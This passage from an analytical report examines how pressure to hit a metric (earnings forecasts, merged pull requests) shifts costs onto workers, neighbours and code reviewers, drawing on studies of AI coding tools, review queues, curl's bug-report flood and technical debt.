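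Managers can also reach the forecast by persuading analysts to lower it. About 81% of the executives in the survey by Graham et al. said they guided analysts to some degree. If managers who are skilled at this also run less careful companies, the comparison would reflect a lasting trait rather than a response to pressure. Comparing a company with itself over time removes this problem if the trait stays the same, but not if, for example, a new chief executive changes both the guidance and the safety culture.

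The harm itself could affect whether a company meets its forecast. Injuries cost money and disrupt work, so they should make a company more likely to miss, which would hide the pattern rather than create it. Pollution is less straightforward, because regulation can change a company's reported profit. *E vs. G* found that polluting companies in China used bookkeeping to report lower earnings after the government introduced automatic air monitoring, apparently to attract less attention from regulators. This does not explain the finding of Liu and colleagues, but it means that investors are not the only influence on reported profit in a heavily regulated industry.

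Another weakness is that the toxic-release data give only one total for each year, so they cannot show whether releases rose after managers realised they were close to the forecast. However, the link weakened steadily when the researchers replaced the final forecast with ones from earlier in the year. This is consistent with managers aiming at the figure they expect investors to use.

The outcome data also come largely from the companies themselves, though not from their accountants. If pressured companies hid more injuries than others, the true gap would be larger than the recorded one. Expensive insurance gives employers a reason to prevent injuries but also a reason not to record them, so the lower rates in high-premium states may partly reflect unrecorded injuries. For toxic releases, a government audit of reports from the mid-1990s found that plants' estimates were within 3% of the auditors'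 in most industries. Chinese pollution data from before 2012 deserve more caution, because *E vs G* says that the automatic system announced that year made it much harder for local governments to manipulate readings. The data used by Liu and colleagues end just as that system was being introduced.

Wei, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Spotlight*, used daily satellite data, which don't depend on firms' own reports, and found that fine-particle pollution around Chinese manufacturers dropped significantly at the time of scheduled investor visits. The study examines visits rather than earnings forecasts, but it supports an assumption the other pollution studies have to make, that factories can change their emissions at short notice and do so for the sake of investors.

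Later research has mostly found similar effects. UCLA Anderson Review lists studies finding that companies that just meet forecasts are nearly 14% more likely to commit wage theft, such as refusing overtime pay. Injury rates are also 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Another study found that safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies and took them off the stock market. Removing the pressure to meet analysts' forecasts could explain the improvement, but so could the new owners' desire for a clean safety record before they sell. Many of the follow-up studies use Caskey and Ozel's method of identifying pressured companies, so they would share any flaw in it.

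However, the toxic-release study found no increase in sulphur dioxide at American companies, and no sign that its suspect companies had cut research or advertising, although Roychowdhury's results suggest they would. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may be specific to their sample. Caskey and Ozel's injury records stop in 2011, when funding for that data collection ended, but their result could now be tested on newer and much larger data. OSHA's *2024 Work Related Injury and Illness Summary* covers more than 390,000 establishments and nearly 1.5 million cases.

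### Net loss or cost transfer?

The three studies do not show whether the extra injuries and pollution were a net loss, because they do not give monetary values for both the companies' savings and the harm to everyone else.

Whether the cuts caused a net loss depends on how much they saved and how much the additional injuries cost. At the workplace with 1,000 employees, a 12% increase means about 4.4 more injuries a year. By a rough calculation, cuts that saved $100,000 there would cause a net loss only if the average injury cost more than about $23,000, counting medical care, lost earnings, pain and disruption at work. OSHA's records include injuries that needed professional medical attention or time off work, so some would cost far less than this and others far more. The same cut could therefore cause a net loss at one workplace, such as a foundry, but only move costs to other people at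 another, such as a warehouse.

The gain in this calculation is the $100,000, not the fall in share price the company avoided. If investors pay more for a share because they don't know the company met its forecast by cutting safety, the sellers gain what the buyers lose. The $100 million at stake in the first example explains why managers make the cut, but most of it would not be a gain to society.

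Shareholders can lose as well. In the survey's example, a project costs $100 and returns $116 a year later. At a 12% cost of capital, that return is worth about $103.60 today, so a company that rejects the project to protect this quarter's earnings gives up about $3.60, with no gain to workers or neighbours. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal concluded that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time. Injuries may also hurt shareholders. UCLA Anderson Review cites earlier research that found a company's value falls when its injury rate rises.

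By contrast, *The impact of abnormal real earnings management to meet earnings benchmarks* (Al-Shattarat, Hussainey and Al-Shattarat, 2022), a study of British companies from 2009 to 2015, found that those that changed their operations and just avoided a loss, or just matched the previous year's earnings, performed better afterwards. Companies that made similar changes without meeting either target performed worse. The researchers interpret the first result as a signal from managers who expect good years ahead and make the changes to meet a target because their companies can absorb the effects. American studies have found both better and worse performance afterwards.

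Companies that expected good years might have done even better without the cuts, so the British result does not show that the cuts were beneficial. The study also measured performance from the companies' own accounts, so a safety cut that raised profits would count as a success even if workers were injured as a result.

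## AI output and the people who check it

When AI tools help people write more code or more reports, somebody usually still has to check the output. The numbers managers use to judge the writers rarely include the reviewers' time. *Review load*, the work each human reviewer must do to check output in a given period, is therefore outside the measured objective in many workplaces, and even a modest rise in output can put reviewers under severe strain.

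### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

Suppose one reviewer can check an average of 10 items a day. Items arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. Call the reviewer's capacity μ, the number of arrivals a day λ, and the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review W. A new item finds λW others ahead of it on average. Each of them takes an average of 1/μ of a day, and so does the new item itself, which gives

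W = (λW + 1)/μ, or W = 1/(μ − λ).

| Arrivals a day | Average days until the review is finished | Average number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |

If arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, output rises by 19% but the average time quadruples, from half a day to two days. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue never reaches a stable length. At 11, the queue grows by about one item a day.

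A manager who counts finished items will see only the 19% increase in output. The waiting time may not reveal the strain either, because reviewers can hurry. If the reviewer spends 13% less time on each item, capacity rises to 11.5 items a day and the wait returns to half a day. The manager then sees more output and no extra delay, although every item has had less attention.

It may be sensible to give some items less attention than others. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model an AI system that gives each task a risk score, s, and then either finishes the task itself or passes it to a person. If it finishes the task, the expected cost of errors is c(s), which rises with s. A human review costs h and also delays everything behind it in the queue. Let V(q) be the expected future cost when q tasks are in the queue. The system should ask a person only if

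c(s) ≥ h + V(q + 1) − V(q).

The last two terms are the delay penalty for making the queue one task longer, and this penalty rises as the queue grows. Wang and Rachev prove that the optimal policy is therefore to require a higher risk score before involving a person when the queue is long. In their simulation, c(s) is normally 50s² and h is 2. If adding a task to the queue would delay nobody, a person should see any task with a score of at least 0.2. If it would add a delay penalty of 6, the threshold rises to 0.4.

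An organisation may consider some tasks too risky to leave to the AI. Wang and Rachev also show that if these tasks alone arrive faster than people can review them, no rule for dividing the work can succeed. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day and 30% of its changes are too risky to accept unread. At 20 changes a day, it has to review 6, which is within its capacity. If AI tools double its output, it has to review 12, and either the queue grows by two a day or people stop checking some of the risky changes.

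The simulation also shows that a short queue can be misleading. With a fixed bar for human review, the queue averaged only 0.22 tasks, but the rate of severe errors was 41%. A policy that adjusted the bar to the queue and to the AI's current reliability had about six tasks in the queue and a severe error rate of 2.5%. The fixed bar apparently cost 58 a minute, close to the cost of about 64 for leaving everything to the AI in this setting, so it probably sent people very little work. With the same inputs, a fixed bar of 0.3 would cost only about 23, so the result doesn't prove that fixed bars are bad in general.

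Wang and Rachev assume that human reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue. Their model therefore leaves out reviewers who read less carefully to keep up, which may be the most common response to a long queue.

### A company that tried to double its output

In software, a *pull request* is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company allowed the analysis on condition that it was not named.

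The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Not all of this was necessarily due to AI. To separate its effect from everything else that changed in those months, He and colleagues used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change over the same period in a group that was not. In an invented example, one developer starts using AI and a colleague does not:

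| | Pull requests a month before | Pull requests a month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who starts using AI | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Colleague who does not | 20 | 24 | × 1.2 |

The colleague's increase stands for whatever affected everyone, such as pressure from the target. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 leaves an effect of 1.25. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn this division into a subtraction. The developers' starting levels could differ without affecting the result, since the method compares changes.

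The method assumes that the two developers' output would have changed by the same proportion if neither had used AI. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether output in the two groups was changing at the same rate beforehand. He et al. found that developers' output was flat in the months before they began using AI. This makes the assumption more plausible, though a developer might still have started using AI in the same month as a large new project.

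Developers at the company started using AI at different times, so a developer who started in March can serve as a comparison for one who starts in October. But if the March developer's output is still rising because of AI, the October developer's gain will look too small. Some newer versions of the method avoid this by using only people who have not started yet as the comparison group.

| Estimate | Output multiplied by |
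|---|---|
| Raw change from early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Main estimate, for April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.46 |
| Average change on starting to use AI, compared with colleagues in the same month | 1.22 |
| The same, using only colleagues who had not yet started | 1.14 or 1.18, depending on the method |

The main estimate of 1.46 combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a larger gain that builds up with use. The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for the jump. He et al. measure accumulated use by the number of lines AI has written for a developer, and developers who are productive for other reasons will also accumulate more of these lines. The researchers therefore treat the larger gain as an association and are more confident in its direction than in its size.

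The two lowest estimates are also statistically weak. The 1.14 passes only a lenient significance test, and the 1.18 fails even that. He and colleagues argue that both are too low, because they average the early and late months of a growing effect and treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as an effect of the date rather than of AI. That seems reasonable. AI probably raised output at this company, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the increase was a seventh or a half.

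Developers do not seem to have raised the count simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces, which would have been the easiest way. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. There was also little change at the date of the announcement, when people trying to please the chief technology officer would presumably have started splitting their work. The count therefore seems to reflect a real increase in activity, although longer code is not always more useful. Bug fixes rose even faster than features, and it is unclear from the data whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

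### What the count left out

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over the period, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review (at least one comment from the reviewer) fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

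Percentages alone don't show how counts change when the total triples. The next table converts them to counts for every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, both in total and, slightly, per reviewer, so they had not obviously become idle or careless. But the number of pull requests that nobody commented on quadrupled, from 61 to 245, and the number that no person reviewed at all grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

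A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have spent an hour reading it carefully or a few seconds not reading it at all. The study by He and colleagues counted pull requests and did not measure the hours reviewers spent, so "twice the load" refers to the number of pull requests reviewers received. Their working time may have risen by much less.

The company's waiting times followed the pattern of a queue near its limit. Across all pull requests, the 90th-percentile wait rose during 2025 to a peak near 66 hours, then fell because more changes bypassed the slow queue. Late in the period, the company had begun to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Among pull requests with a substantive human review, the 90th-percentile wait rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114 and was still about 73 in 2026.

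This resembles Wang and Rachev's advice to raise the threshold for sending items to human review when the queue is long. But their policy works only if reviewers still see the riskiest items, and the published figures don't show whether they did.

The target measured only the increase in merged pull requests, so a change that three colleagues had discussed for a week counted the same as one that no person had read. It also left out the cost of the tools. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. An engineer's salary would still be much higher than the monthly spending per developer, so the money may have been well spent.

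The evidence suggests no sudden drop in code quality. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, stayed flat as a share of pull requests. In the week after merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Authors seem to have been busier after AI-written changes, without spending an unusual share of their time on repairs.

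These measures would miss many problems. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting or fixing it, and fewer people were reading the code. The study would also miss problems that take months to appear and code that works but is hard to change later, which other researchers have tested in experiments. Developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. The study by He and colleagues therefore neither shows harm to quality nor rules it out.

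The study does show a narrower harm, in that substantive reviews became slower and reviewers had more to deal with. If the new features were valuable, the company may well have benefited overall. It controlled both the target and the review process and owned all the data, so it may have accepted the change in review as a trade-off. But it could not have made that decision using only the metric it had chosen to track.

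The result also comes from one company, with generous budgets for AI tools and many new projects. In code from before 2022, the estimated rise in output was only 12% and was not statistically significant. Companies with mostly old code might see a smaller rise in pull requests, or they might set the same target and find other ways to reach it.

### What reviewers say about the change

Pull request records cannot show whether reviewers are struggling. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there in July and August 2026. People who were developers before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now. The table omits those who saw no change.

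| | Worse or more often | Better or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Authors who cannot explain their own change | 49% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lack necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Authors who don't understand their own pull requests shift work to the reviewer. One interviewee described trying to coach a colleague's AI through review comments, while the colleague only passed messages between them. AI tools remove a limit on how much unexamined code can reach a reviewer, because authors no longer have to understand a change at least well enough to write it themselves.

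One improvement is that AI tools write fuller descriptions, which probably explains the last row of the table. According to the survey, authors also ignored reviewers' comments less often than before, although several interviewees complained of the opposite. Most of the interviewees had very heavy review loads, so their experience may be unusual.

Besides catching mistakes, review helps developers learn a codebase and train junior colleagues. In the survey, 62% said reviews now feel less like opportunities for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. A company that counts merged pull requests would not notice this loss, and might not notice its effects for years.

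The survey measured people's impressions, and only about 9% of those invited took part. Overloaded reviewers might have been more likely to respond because they wanted to complain, or less likely because they were too busy. Still, the answers agree with the records that He and colleagues analysed at a different company. At both companies, volume rose, pull requests grew larger and reviewers examined them less thoroughly.

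### Who does the extra checking

The extra work may fall mostly on experienced people. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, around June 2021. That month GitHub, which hosts most such projects, released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot that suggested code as developers typed. Today's tools can write and submit a whole pull request, so the size of the effect in 2021 is a poor guide to the present.

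Copilot officially supported five programming languages at first, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared projects and developers using these languages with those using other languages, such as Java and C++, in the year before Copilot's release and the year after. They could not see who used Copilot, so they chose projects owned by Microsoft, which also owns GitHub, because people working on them were more likely to have access.

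Projects in the supported languages received about 4% more pull requests, and each needed slightly more rework before it was accepted. The least active quarter of developers made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of code changes). The most active quarter, the study's "core developers", made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, or about ten more per developer each year.

Ten extra reviews can hardly account for such a large fall in commits, unless each took many days. Part of the fall could be statistical. Xu and colleagues ranked developers by activity before the release, and people tend to be less busy after an unusually busy year, whatever tools they use. Similarly, those at the bottom of the ranking tend to become more active. Comparing each group with equally active developers in the other languages would remove this problem. They say they analysed the groups separately,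 but the equation they print contains no term that separates them.

The increase in reviews is harder to explain this way, because a developer who was becoming less active overall should have done fewer. It is also less certain, because when Xu and colleagues tested whether reviewing rose more among core developers than among everyone else, the difference passed only the lenient test of significance. The study is best read as an early sign that AI can help newcomers write more code while experienced developers do more of the checking. It does not establish that this exchange was bad, since some of the newcomers' code was presumably useful and a few of them may have gone on to become reviewers.

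### Does automated review remove the load or move it?

If AI can write code faster than people can check it, an obvious answer is to have AI check it too. We can use the queue formula to work out when this will help. The reviewer who can check 10 items a day and receives 9.5 returns each one after an average of two days, including the wait. If an AI assistant cuts the checking time per item by 20%, the reviewer can check 12.5 items a day, and the average falls to a third of a day.

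But people may submit more when they expect quick feedback. Suppose arrivals then rise by 10%, to 10.45 a day. With the 20% saving, the average wait is only about half a day. With a 5% saving, capacity is about 10.5 a day and the average wait grows to 13 days. The assistant has to save about 9% of the time per item to keep the wait where it was.

In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers who began using the tool with 1,902 whose reviews never involved it. Those who began using it went on to review about 10% more pull requests than the comparison group, with about 14% more comments on each.

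The average combines two different trends. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, returned to their earlier level and then fell below the comparison group's level. Pull requests from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were simpler programs than AI agents and followed fixed rules, for example to update a component when a new version appears. An AI-written change that a person submits counts as human in these data, so the two trends do not compare human code with AI code.

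Pull requests from human accounts were also merged slightly faster with AI review, while those from automated accounts were merged more slowly. At any given moment, a pull request from a human account was about 4% more likely to be merged if the AI reviewer had looked at it, and one from an automated account was about 21% less likely. The benefit was smaller for larger pull requests, so it may shrink if AI tools are making pull requests larger.

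Maintainers chose whether to use the tool, so the 10% increase in reviews is hard to interpret. A maintainer whose project was becoming popular would have had more pull requests anyway and more reason to want help. The study also counted maintainers as adopters if they came across the AI reviewer on a pull request, which is more likely for someone who reviews more of them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc did not measure the time spent on reviews. If the tool cut the time per review by 15%, a maintainer who did 10% more reviews would still spend less time on them than before.

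At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 78% of surveyed developers said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said that it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who did not. The most likely reason is that reviewers who are already overloaded turn to AI. The survey cannot show how these reviewers would have managed without it.

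AI review saves developers reading time, but they spend some of that time checking its comments. Among developers who had seen AI-written comments on pull requests, 89% had checked whether they were valid. 54% said AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 28% said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. A false alarm takes up the reviewer's time immediately, while a missed fault may take up someone else's time much later.

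Automated review eliminates work if it finds what a person would have found and nobody has to repeat the search. If authors or reviewers have to sort good comments from bad ones, or users run into faults that a person would have caught, it shifts work to them instead. At He and colleagues' company, it took a large share of pull requests away from human reviewers. We would need to know what the AI reviewers missed, and what people would have missed in their place, to say how much of that work was eliminated.

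### Reviewers outside the organisation

A company that overloads its own reviewers will eventually notice, because its releases slow down or its reviewers leave. Someone who sends work to another organisation has less reason to care about the reviewers' workload, because they may gain money or recognition while strangers do the checking.

The maintainers of curl, free software for transferring data with many billions of installations, had this problem. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid for each genuine security vulnerability reported, according to LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, then found that AI tools had made it easy to write a convincing report about a vulnerability that did not exist. In one example he has shown, the faulty function, the crash and the technical evidence for it were all invented.

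In January 2026 the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. Some described real bugs, but none of the 20 reports it had received so far that year identified a vulnerability. The project ended its bug bounty at the end of the month. It said the payments had given people too strong an incentive to invent problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

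The poor reports largely stopped, but the workload did not shrink. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, October 2026), a set of slides, describes good reports arriving in large numbers. Each takes hours to days to assess, longer than a bad report, because the maintainers cannot dismiss it at a glance. Many describe real bugs that are not security problems. Several people often send the same finding because they use the same tools, and few reports include a fix.

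Stenberg (2026) wrote in the 24 October issue of his newsletter *Daniel's week* that the project was receiving about ten new reports a day. Even at one hour each, checking them would take one person about ten hours a day. The project also had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with. It was receiving many more pull requests written with AI, some from people who seemed not to understand them, and it cut the limit on open pull requests to two per contributor.

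On 26 October, curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that others could help. Security teams normally keep a vulnerability secret until they have fixed it. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that he expected no relief for several months. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Attackers can read the public reports too, so the new policy may move some risk from the maintainers to curl's users, though that risk is probably small for minor flaws.

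Projects invite some of this checking work themselves. curl asked to join a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, and on 5 November it received one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low, and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, pointed out that others with similar tools would probably have found and reported the same flaws anyway.

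It is hard to tell how much of curl's workload is due to AI. The project once required submitters to declare whether they had used it, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to Stenberg's account in LWN. The bounty's effect is just as hard to isolate. Poor reports may have declined because the bounty ended, or because newer AI models invent fewer bugs. But large numbers of reports returned without any payment, which suggests that the bounty was not the main reason for the volume.

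The reports have also become more useful. When 20 in a row contained no vulnerability, they led to only a few ordinary bug fixes, and the time spent on them was close to a net loss. Finding thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities in software with billions of installations is much more valuable. The reports may now do far more good than harm overall, but curl's users get the benefit while a handful of maintainers still do the work. If those maintainers gave up, the users would be worse off too.

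Academic reviewers face a similar rise. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026, the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, the committee has limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under the authors' names, and asked for a video of an author explaining the work.

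The list doesn't show how many of these papers AI helped to write, or how many of them are poor. AI has recently solved important open problems in the field, so some of the increase may be good results that would not otherwise exist. The new rules also make the editions harder to compare. The limit of five and the video should, if anything, have reduced submissions, but a public listing might attract authors who want to establish that they proved something first. Still, a doubling in one year, after two years at about the same level, is hard to explain by ordinary growth in the field.

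A conference has to announce its decisions by a fixed date, so it cannot postpone reviewing the extra submissions. If reviewers spend the same total hours as they did on 800 papers, each paper will get a little under half as much time. The committee allows reviewers to use AI, which may make up for some of the lost time. If it doesn't, the programme will still appear on schedule, but readers will be left to find the mistakes that reviewers had no time to catch.

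## Whether AI-written code costs more to maintain

Reviewers who are short of time may also approve code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Programmers call this problem *technical debt*. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) use the term for any design or coding choice that is convenient in the short term but can make later changes more expensive or even impossible.

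Suppose an online shop's program uses the sales tax rate in 40 places. A careful programmer stores the rate once and refers to it everywhere else, while a hasty one types "20%" 40 times. Both programs charge every customer the right amount. When the government changes the rate, the first program needs one edit and the second needs 40. If a programmer misses any of those 40, the shop will charge some customers the wrong tax.

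A test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. These two programs give the same output for every input, so no such test can distinguish them. To find the difference, somebody has to read the code or try to change it.

Technical debt adds work only when someone changes the code. This makes software a good place to test whether work has been shifted to later maintenance, because researchers can set the same next task on two versions of a program and compare how hard it is. Only some of the studies below do this. Others measure how complicated the code is, or ask maintainers whether they would accept it.

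### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It used difference-in-differences, as did some of the same researchers in their later study of the company that doubled its pull requests.

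| | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +29% |
| Duplicated code | +7% (not significant) |
| Warnings from a code checker | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month. After two months this gain in speed was gone, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

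Much of this increase came from the projects getting bigger, since more code generally means more warnings and complexity. In a second analysis that accounted for this growth, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. This suggests that Cursor's users wrote somewhat more complicated code, but by much less than 42%.

He and colleagues also write that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added the following month by 64.5%, but their estimated coefficient of −0.718 implies a cut of 1 − 2^−0.718, or 39%. By the same formula, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22%. That reduction matters, but it is too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared. The researchers think many developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

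The projects chose to adopt Cursor, so some other change could have caused both the adoption and the extra complexity. However, the increases were larger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's settings also wrote most of the code, as we would expect if Cursor caused them. Users could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the researchers could not see which they used. The data end in August 2025, so they cover no model released in 2026.

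### An experiment with a second developer

Complexity matters mainly if it makes the next change harder, and Borg and colleagues tested directly whether code written with AI is harder to change. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second stage, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 other developers one of these solutions to extend without AI. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professionals.

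AI cut the median time for the first task by 31%. In the second stage, developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the quality of the resulting code was also similar. The study therefore found no evidence that using AI in the first stage made the code harder to maintain.

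Borg and colleagues could still have missed a moderate slowdown. The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes would be a slowdown of about 22%. They had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second stage to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but they had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting one. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the times are the developers' own estimates.

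The experiment took place between October 2024 and January 2025. Most participants who used AI worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. One developer with 30 years' experience said he constantly had to remind the AI to follow current best practice. The result is good evidence about code closely supervised by an experienced person, but weaker for code that an agent writes and nobody reads.

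### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with human judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but the maintainers often could not have used its working code without changes. METR found problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and hard-to-read code.

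METR (2026) published a larger study in March 2026. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, nearly all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have merged only 68% of the human solutions, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

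Not all of these rejections were about technical debt. Some changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers who reject code for those reasons are predicting that it will cause trouble later. They have good reason to expect this, but METR did not check whether they were right. The AI models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after hearing the objections.

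The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the study. Later Claude models did better, and most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Maintainers' approval seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was much smaller and no longer significant when METR counted only the best model at each date. This trend is not a safe guide to the models of late 2026.

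### When a model has to live with its own code

A careless choice may cause little trouble at the next change but a lot at the tenth. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore make a model build on its own earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the model writes a tool that searches Python files. It must then add support for other languages, more complicated searches and automatic corrections, without knowing what comes next. The instructions specify only what the program should do, so the model has to choose its own design and build on it in later steps.

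The researchers measured how far complexity was concentrated in a few functions, the named blocks that make up a program. Each function has a "mass":

mass = (number of independent paths through the function) × √(lines of code).

*Erosion* is the share of total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the model then adds a new feature to the large function, giving it 30 paths and 144 lines, its mass rises to 360 and erosion to 64%.

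Erosion increased in 77% of the models' runs. In one problem, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model repeated nearly the same code for each of seven settings. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in about as many runs. The table gives average scores for some of the 15 models and for 473 open-source projects. A step counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier steps.

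| | Steps solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid sloppy code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Open-source projects | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Newer models did not always write tidier code. OpenAI's models wrote much tidier code by GPT-5.5 than at GPT-5.2 Codex, while Anthropic's got slightly worse between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. These results are a poor basis for predicting how the stronger models released since then would score.

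The row for GPT-5.5 with special instructions raises doubts about the measures. Its code was less eroded than the average open-source project, yet it solved fewer steps than GPT-5.5 with ordinary instructions, and each step cost slightly more. If erosion made later changes much harder, we would expect the opposite. The instructions may have led the model to focus less on correctness, which would hide any benefit from the tidier code.

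Orlanski and colleagues also found that the average cost of a step grew 2.2 times from the start of a problem to the end. But a larger program takes longer to read, and later steps may be harder. To separate these effects from that of poor design, researchers would have to run the same late step on well-designed code.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) comes closer to this. It compares agents that work continuously on one program with agents that start each task from the project's official code. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models from eight providers and found that they struggled in particular to avoid breaking working features. Both results show that errors accumulate, but not whether an agent's code is hard to extend or already broken.

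### The newest measurement

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) separated these two possibilities in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Coding agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work, with the same instructions and tests both times. The researchers tested five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

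The table shows how often the agent completed the new task with all the tests from earlier tasks passing too.

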